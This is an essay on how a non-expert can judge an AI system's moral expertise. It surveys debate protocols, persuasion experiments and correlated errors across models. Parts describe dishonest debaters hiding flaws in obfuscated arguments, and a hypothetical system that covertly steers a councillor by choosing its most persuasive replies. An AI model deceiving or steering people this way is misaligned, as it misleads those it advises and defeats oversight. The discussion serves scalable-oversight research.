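Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant. The third assumption implies that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the gambles, and society's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the gambles. So the rule that turns individual utilities into society's must turn the midpoint of two lists into the midpoint of the two results. By the same argument with a biased coin, the rule must also preserve weighted averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

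The councillor could have a program check every line of this proof, but she might still reject an axiom. Suppose the town has one job left and two equally needy workers, Ana and Ben, and the council is indifferent about who gets it. The axioms imply the council must also be indifferent between giving the job to Ana and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 to argue that society's preferences need not satisfy the axioms.

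The theorem also doesn't determine the weights or whether the salmon are among the individuals whose utilities count, which is what she most needs to know. The argument would be valid whether it included the salmon or left them out. A program also can't check the translation from symbols into English. "Utility" here only represents someone's preferences among gambles, so anyone who takes it to measure how well that person's life is going has added a premise.

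Other theorems show that several attractive principles can't all be true. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every theory of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, has at least one counterintuitive implication. Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one of the principles, but the proof doesn't show which one.

Anyone who meets a valid argument for an unwelcome conclusion must either accept the conclusion or doubt a premise. For example, some plausible premises together imply what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Suppose the councillor gives each of two premises a probability of 90 per cent, and the conclusion only 5 per cent. The probability that both premises are true is at least 80 per cent,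 so if they imply the conclusion, it must be at least that probable. She now knows that her probabilities are inconsistent, but not which of them to change. Some philosophers have accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, and others have doubted a premise. A moral expert would know which response is right, but a system could write a flawless proof without knowing this, so the proof alone can't verify that the system is an expert.

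### Small questions

The system could divide the third step of the farm argument into questions that the councillor finds easier, instead of proving it. AI researchers call this approach factored cognition. As *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains, a person splits a difficult task into subtasks, each of which she can solve in a manageable time.

The councillor might ask how bad the parasites are for one salmon, how bad a year without work is for one person, and how many of each there are. Suppose closure would put ninety people out of work for a year each. If one salmon's suffering is a thousandth as bad as a year of unemployment, the suffering of 200,000 salmon is as bad as 200 years of unemployment, which is more than the ninety years closure would cause. If it is a ten-thousandth as bad, the salmon's suffering is only as bad as 20 years of unemployment. She can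 understand the question about one salmon, but she can't tell whether a thousandth or a ten-thousandth is right any better than she could answer the original question.

Adding up the answers may also be a mistake. A judge who scored each consideration separately could wrongly condemn a lie that protects a surprise party. Multiplying and adding suits a moral view on which only total suffering matters. Someone who thinks the town owes more to its workers than to its fish would need to combine the answers differently, and how to combine them is itself a moral question.

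### Debate between two systems

Dividing a hard question can produce far more small questions than anyone has time to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems should find the few that matter by arguing with each other:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
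3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each debater raises the point that most damages the other's case.

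In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below some enormous number. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

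Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this with a simple program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time.

### Flaws that nobody can find

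In later tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both she and her opponent, Bob, know that she is wrong about at least one range. But Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He has to guess, and he will probably challenge a true statement and lose.

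Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion but can't say which premise is false is in a similar position to Bob, except that Bob has a reliable test which shows that Alice is wrong. The person rejecting the conclusion has only her conviction that it is false, and she might be mistaken.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the full argument may be much too long for an AI system to produce.

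*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different solution. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and earns points if it is right. Suppose the prover has made ten claims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover can't tell which of these estimates is badly wrong, so it gains very little from hiding the flaw.

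This protects the judge from bad arguments, but it also rejects some good ones. An honest prover needs a "stable" argument, in which small doubts about individual claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

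If every step of an argument is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps. With fifty steps, a 2 per cent chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to fail, if no two errors ever occurred together. Many philosophical arguments depend on every step in this way. A moral verdict supported by several independent reasons would be more secure, because it could still stand if one of them failed.

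Even experts can overlook a flaw in a long argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error. The theory also treats the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as the truth. If the councillor is wrong about how bad the parasites are for one salmon, the verdict will reflect her mistake even if the debate is perfect.

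### How well debate has worked

The main experiments of 2024 had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this contrast to suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking answers better. The councillor has already read the reports, so her situation is closer to the one in which debate helped less.

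Elasky and colleagues then tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, a second copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with showing the judge only the proposer's defence. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

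A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can verify this. The nearest equivalent in ethics is a counterexample. A critic of the fourth step in the farm argument might describe a family that poisons the rats in its kitchen. The poison makes the rats suffer severely to spare people what may be a lesser harm, yet few people think using it is wrong. But the councillor has to use her own moral judgment to decide whether the case refutes the principle or shows that the family should stop.

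Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known developments in science and technology, chosen so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges picked the true statement of a pair 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. When a single model argued for one side and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

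This is some evidence that people should hear two opposing systems instead of one. Still, the judges who read a debate were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Replacing people with weaker AI judges was less promising. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

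### Debates about moral questions

All these experiments had an answer key, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right, but nobody can do this for the salmon farm. Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2018. They wrote that someone could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?"

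In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views and kept only the questions on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When both debaters spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5 per cent of the time on average, even though the debaters swapped sides. The researchers suspect that the judge's existing views played a large part. However, some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so the judge may sometimes have favoured the same side because that side had the better arguments.

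When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the one who spoke second in nearly every pairing. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when three models debated about 1,000 everyday quarrels, the format of the debate affected their verdicts. The order of speaking has no bearing on what is right, so a verdict that depends on it is as suspect as one that depends on the wording of a question. The councillor could test for this by running the debate again with the order reversed.

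Researchers could measure accuracy in at least some moral debates by using cases that a single fact decides. In the inspector's case, leaving the outbreak out of her report misleads nobody if the council already has the results. A researcher could bury that fact in a long file, have two systems debate whether the inspector may omit the outbreak, and count how often judges reach the right answer. This would show whether debate brings important considerations to a judge's attention, but not whether it helps a judge weigh fish against jobs when she already knows about both.

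The 2025 debates also provided some support for the assumption that lies are harder to defend. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. But this advantage goes to the sincere debater, who may be wrong. If both systems had learned from the same books that fish hardly matter, the one arguing to keep the farm open would have the advantage even if the farm should close.

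## Persuasiveness and the appearance of expertise

Suppose the councillor questions the system about the salmon farm for twenty minutes and ends up convinced that the farm should close. She may take this as a sign that the system knows what it is talking about, but how good a sign it is depends on how easily the system could have convinced her of something false.

### When being persuaded is evidence

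Being persuaded by an AI system is evidence that it is right only if it persuades people more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it persuades 30 per cent of readers when it is right and 28 per cent when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. If a councillor initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a farm should close, and the system persuades her that it should, she should raise her estimate to about 52 per cent. But a persuaded person usually feels much surer than that, so she would have to discount her own conviction.

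A more persuasive system isn't necessarily more informative. One that persuaded 90 per cent of readers when right and 84 per cent when wrong would have the same likelihood ratio of 1.07. A clumsy system that persuaded only 6 per cent when right and 2 per cent when wrong would have a ratio of 3. If it persuaded the councillor, her confidence that it was right should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, most of the people it persuades will end up with true beliefs, but its persuasiveness contributes little to this. With the 30 and 28 per cent figures, a verdict that persuaded the councillor would have a 95.3 per cent chance of being right, compared with 95 per cent before she read the argument. Nearly all of her confidence would have to come from the system's reliability, which she would need to establish another way.

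The likelihood ratio also depends on the reader. Someone who is good at spotting moral errors will seldom accept a bad argument, so her agreement is evidence that the argument is good. A novice may accept bad arguments almost as readily as good ones, so the people who most need advice get the least evidence from being persuaded.

A confident manner is weak evidence of expertise, since people can learn it without learning the subject. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they did among the sophists and do in adversarial courts. AI companies also have a commercial reason to make their systems sound wise, and may train them on users' approval.

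### Ratings of moral advice

The best-known studies of AI systems' apparent expertise in ethics asked people to rate written answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the researchers chose the other from the best answers of 68 undergraduates. They did not at first tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages.

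Readers judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not more compassionate. Their median overall score was 1.4 in GPT-4's favour, where 10 would mean preferring it every time. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent of readers correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer on average, and 70 per cent of readers said they had noticed a difference in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

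Even if readers based their preference on substance, it is weak evidence about the quality of GPT-4's verdicts. Nearly everyone knows that armed robbery is wrong, so readers were mostly comparing explanations of something they already believed.

Dillion and colleagues used harder questions and found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored GPT-4o higher on almost every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference. But GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Appiah's columns.

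Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, so that readers would be less likely to choose on style alone. The readers were online participants, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions. Readers who rated each piece of advice separately found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only about a dozen experts made these choices, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

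These ratings all concern models that are now old, and they may partly reflect real quality. Good advice ought to seem thoughtful to a thoughtful reader, and polished writing should impress ethics specialists less than it impresses most people. People also notice when advice is absurd. Landes and colleagues instructed one version of their adviser to be useless, and its advice to a participant with lazy teammates was to try daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version −33 on average and the helpful version 38.

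High ratings can therefore help the councillor rule out systems that talk nonsense, but they help less with choosing between two systems that both sound thoughtful but disagree about the farm.

### Advice that changes moral judgments

People can follow advice they say they distrust and fail to follow advice they rate highly. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice shifted people's judgments about the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. Landes and colleagues tested more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences for keeping the promise and four for taking the extra money.

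In the first experiment, 189 people each read either selfish or altruistic advice on six such dilemmas. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a doctorate rather than to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In another experiment, participants received a recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If people are persuaded just as much without hearing any reasons, the fact that they were persuaded can't show that the reasons were good. The result may not apply to a hard question that someone has studied for weeks, as the councillor has.

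Distrust of AI does not seem to protect people much from being persuaded by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. Meincke and colleagues found that distrust also weakens once people read the AI's advice. In a second study, with 642 participants, 72.6 per cent preferred a human expert to an AI adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice with labels showing the source, only 53.2 per cent preferred the human's. Without labels, 46.3 per cent did.

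### Out-persuading the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a system which persuades better than any human must understand the subject better. In three of the paper's four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information, which Hackenburg's earlier study (*Science*, 2025) had found to be the most effective strategy.

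Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems increased agreement by about 13 points out of 100. Ordinary members of the public increased it by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

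The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This limit reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

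These are correlations, so they don't prove that extra claims caused the persuasion. Some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the systems weren't dishonest in general. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even for facts that anyone could look up. The councillor has no obvious reason to expect to do better with moral claims, which she can't look up.

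The effects also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading over months would not help the councillor, who has to vote on Thursday.

### Arguing both sides

A controlled experiment could help separate a system's skill at persuasion from the strength of its case:

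1. Randomly divide a large number of people into three groups, and ask each person how strongly she favours closing the farm.
2. Have the same system argue as well as it can for closure with one group and for renewal with another. With the remaining group, have it discuss something unrelated.
3. Keep the arguments equal in length and in the number of factual claims.
4. Ask everyone again, and compare the changes.

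Suppose the case for closure moves people 12 points towards closure, and the case for renewal moves them 11 points towards renewal. Whichever answer is right, the system was about as persuasive when it argued for the wrong one, so the councillor should give little weight to having been persuaded. Nobody needs to know whether the farm should close to reach this conclusion.

A large difference is harder to interpret. If the figures were 12 and 3, the case for closure might be more persuasive because it is correct, or because most people started out in favour of renewal and so had more room to move towards closure. The system's training texts might also have contained better arguments for closure, or the system might argue better for the side it already favours, as the models did in Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions.

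Landes and colleagues ran a similar experiment, giving randomly chosen groups opposite advice from the same model. In their second study, 490 people judged whether a seller could break a promise to an uncle to get a higher price, both before and after reading the advice. Their answers changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice. If the seller ought to keep the promise, GPT-4o was more persuasive when it was wrong. Anyone who thinks the seller may take the higher price would draw the opposite conclusion. The comparison is also limited because participants who already favoured keeping the promise could not move much further in that direction.

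Researchers could avoid the scoring problem by using questions with known answers. For example, they could measure how often a system convinces people of true and false scientific claims, and calculate the likelihood ratio directly. Moral questions with known answers are less suitable because nearly everyone already accepts the answers, so there are few people left to convince. The researchers would therefore have to assume that people who can tell good arguments from bad ones in science can also do so in ethics. That is as uncertain as the assumption that good forecasters are good moral judges.

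### Persuasive experts and hidden errors

We should expect moral experts to persuade people, because someone who understands a moral question well should be able to answer objections and point out what the listener has overlooked. Persuasiveness therefore shouldn't count against a system. If a system repeatedly failed to convince careful listeners who had plenty of time, that would be some evidence against its expertise.

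However, successful persuasion, like successful forecasting, is weaker evidence of moral expertise when systems without that expertise often succeed too. As those systems become more persuasive, the councillor can infer less about a system's expertise from being convinced by it.

A system could also deliberately mislead her without writing anything that looks manipulative. Each time, it could draft several replies that a sincere adviser might give, then send the one that would move her furthest towards a target conclusion. Over a long conversation, small errors in the same direction could add up to a large one. If one of these errors were philosophical, she might be unable to find it, even with a second AI system's help, because philosophers do not agree on which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in their subject.

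If the second system were as capable as the first, it could perhaps predict the effects of the messages and notice that they all pushed her towards closing the farm. It could then warn her that the first system might be steering her. But an honest adviser with good reasons for closing the farm would also keep pushing her in that direction, so she could not tell from the warning whether to change her vote.

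## Agreement among AI systems

The councillor could ask several AI systems instead of relying on one. Suppose five systems from different companies all recommend closing the salmon farm. Their agreement would give her good reason to believe the answer if they reached it independently, like five doctors who examine a patient separately and agree on a diagnosis. But she needs to check that they aren't more like five newspapers printing the same agency report, in which case she would have only one source.

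### What a second opinion adds

Goldman used probability theory to work out when a second believer gives a novice more reason to accept a claim. Let H be the claim that the council ought to close the farm. Let X(H) mean that system X endorses the claim, and Y(H) that system Y does. X's endorsement alone has this likelihood ratio, where the bar means "given that":

P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not H)

If Y endorses H too, we multiply by a second ratio:

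P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)

The second ratio measures all the evidence that Y adds. It is greater than 1 only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false.

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1. A thousand followers therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. A less devoted follower may add nothing either. If a follower agrees with the guru 80 per cent of the time when the guru is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a believer a "non-discriminating reflector".

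Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right if Y might have avoided a mistake that X could have made. Y may have reached the conclusion independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that they failed. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same person.

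Coady (2007, *When experts disagree*) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The claim that followers add nothing looks doubtful when the novice does not know how good the guru is. If people choose their gurus carefully, a guru with many followers is more likely to be reliable, so each follower is some evidence for what the guru believes. Goldman's formula allows for this, because careful people are more likely to follow a guru who is right.

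Coady defends siding with the majority of experts, but with qualifications. He thinks Goldman's principle points towards a real problem, which economists call an information cascade. People who see what others have chosen may sensibly ignore their own evidence, so many people can end up relying on the first few. Likewise, a company that trains its model on a rival's answers has presumably judged the rival's model to be good, but perhaps only at writing code.

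To see how much independence matters, suppose each system would endorse closure with probability 0.8 if closure is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five systems are conditionally independent if, once we know whether closure is right, one system's answer doesn't help predict another's. If five such systems all endorse closure, the ratios multiply to 2⁵, or 32. If the five are copies of one system, the ratio is still 2. Real systems probably fall in between. If each further system agrees with the earlier ones 90 per cent of the time when closure is right and 70 per cent when it is wrong, the ratio is 2 × (0.9/0.7)⁴, or about 5.5.

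| Five systems that all endorse closure | Likelihood ratio | Probability that closure is right, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one system | 2 | 67 per cent |
| Partly independent | 5.5 | 85 per cent |
| Conditionally independent | 32 | 97 per cent |

When systems usually agree, one dissent can outweigh several endorsements. If the fifth of the partly independent systems had opposed closure, the ratio would have fallen to 2 × (0.9/0.7)³ × (0.1/0.3), or about 1.4, which is lower than the ratio of 2 from the first system's endorsement alone.

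Even the figure of 5.5 may be too high, because it assumes that each new system adds as much evidence as the one before. Suppose that, if closure were wrong, there would still be a 20 per cent chance of a shared mistake leading every system to recommend it. The ratio then cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5, however many systems the councillor asks.

### How independent current models are

Researchers can measure shared mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.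 Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because even people who had never met would choose some of the same tempting wrong answers. But that hardly explains why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

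*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of AI models after subtracting the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that were each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so a simple count of agreements makes all good models look alike. After this correction, the mistakes of 130 models still became more similar as the models became more capable, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One system's approval of another's moral advice might therefore partly reflect shared blind spots.

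The models in both studies are old, but newer studies have found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters and did no better than its best member.

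Adding judges to such a panel would hardly help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula, in which N votes with a correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine votes are worth 2.2 if ρ is about 0.39. At that correlation, a hundred votes would be worth only about 2.5.

Agreement should be stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because systems that are wrong can then give different wrong answers. The councillor could ask what the council should do about the farm, and see whether all five systems propose the same condition for renewing the licence. However, models may give similar answers even to open questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" and found that different models' responses were, on average,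 71 to 82 per cent similar.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request look similar even when they express different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's main threshold for convergence. Real pairs of responses passed it two to three times as often, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the convergence is real.

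In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single-word answers. When he asked for a tree, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where he could compare them. When he asked for a virtue, though, the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23 per cent. These results measure shared habits rather than shared errors, since "oak" is a good answer.

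### Agreement on moral questions

Researchers can measure how often AI systems agree on disputed moral questions, but they need an answer key to measure how often the systems make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short cases from the ETHICS dataset to human annotators and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The three models agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts on average, compared with 88 per cent for the annotators.

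The models also gave more similar reasons than people did. People and models explained why they judged everyday acts wrong by choosing from ten principles, such as harm and promise-keeping. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the average overlap was 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. This makes it less likely that the models reached their verdicts independently. It does not prove that they share a bias, because moral experts might also agree on reasons more than other people do.

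Systems from different countries may not be very independent either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten Chinese and ten American models about moral values and about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. All the models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed this only slightly. If a Chinese and an American model both recommended closing the farm, the councillor could not conclude that people from two moral traditions would agree.

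A single system may also give conflicting answers to the same question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that their moral judgments differed substantially between languages. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries changed with the deployment setting. The councillor could have her question translated and check whether all five systems still recommend closure.

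Models disagree much more often when a question forces them to choose between two worthwhile aims. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) also found that patterns of judgement differed by company when 14 models judged 27 moral dilemmas.

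The salmon farm case requires a similar choice, so agreement about it among five companies' systems would be more surprising than agreement that theft is wrong. However, Zhang and colleagues found that when models disagreed strongly, OpenAI's published rules for its models were often unclear or contradictory. Where the rules are clear, models may agree because their developers told them what to do.

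### Why models agree

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so all the models can learn a mistake that is common in books and on the web. But the models do not simply repeat the most common words. In Parikh's study, the most popular answer was also the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories.

Similar tuning also seems to contribute to agreement. Parikh compared successive stages of three openly published training processes and found that models moved furthest towards the common answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies. Other researchers he cites think this stage strengthens tendencies a model already has. Either way, developers who choose similar examples will tend to produce models with similar opinions.

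Models also learn from each other's outputs. Some developers deliberately train new models on older models' answers, and others do so by accident because the web now contains so much AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and this kind of contamination as possible explanations for their results, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check. The councillor therefore can't tell how much any of her five systems learned from another's outputs.

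### What would make agreement informative

More varied answers would not make AI systems' errors independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes a crowd whose estimates are merely spread out from one whose errors are only weakly correlated. If a developer made the answers of five copies of one system more random, the copies would disagree more often but keep the same bias.

Training the systems on different data would help more. For example, a developer could remove everything about farmed animals from one system's training text. If that system still recommended closure after reading the councillor's reports, it would not be repeating what people had written about fish farms. Giving the systems different rules of reasoning, such as those in Shulman's proposal, would help to rule out mistakes caused by a shared method. If a system that relied on intuitions about cases agreed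 with one that relied on general principles, a flaw found in only one of those methods could not explain the agreement. But both systems might still have learned the same mistaken view of how much fish matter.

Agreement is also more informative when a system's training would lead us to expect disagreement. Suppose one system takes the animals' side in most disputes, and would recommend closure 95 per cent of the time when closure is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Another system's training has made it protective of jobs. It would recommend closure 30 per cent of the time when closure is right and 5 per cent of the time when it is wrong, which gives its endorsement a ratio of 6. The councillor should write down what she expects from each system before she asks, because after seeing an answer she could easily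 persuade herself that it was surprising.

Agreement would be especially striking if systems with different training converged on a view that human writing does not favour. If most of the writers they learned from thought that fish hardly mattered, and the systems concluded that fish mattered a great deal, copying could not explain the agreement, but a shared bias might. For instance, all the developers might have rewarded compassion, and the systems might have extended it to fish. Models can also agree on an alternative to the usual answer without any insight. When the models in Parikh's study named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of their answers were "mustard".

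Researchers could estimate how much to discount such agreement by measuring how often the same systems agree on wrong answers in science. The councillor could use that rate as a rough substitute for the 70 per cent in the earlier calculation, though the systems might share more mistakes in ethics than in science.

### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

Some people hope that convergence among AI systems could show that moral truths exist. Astronomers in different countries predict the same eclipses because there are facts about when eclipses happen. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if future AI systems were finding moral truths, we should expect them to converge, and that we could then trust them on the questions where they did.

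Agreement among AI systems is evidence of moral truth only if that agreement would be less likely without such a truth. Models can agree even when a question has no single correct answer. For example, they converge on "oak" when asked to name a tree.

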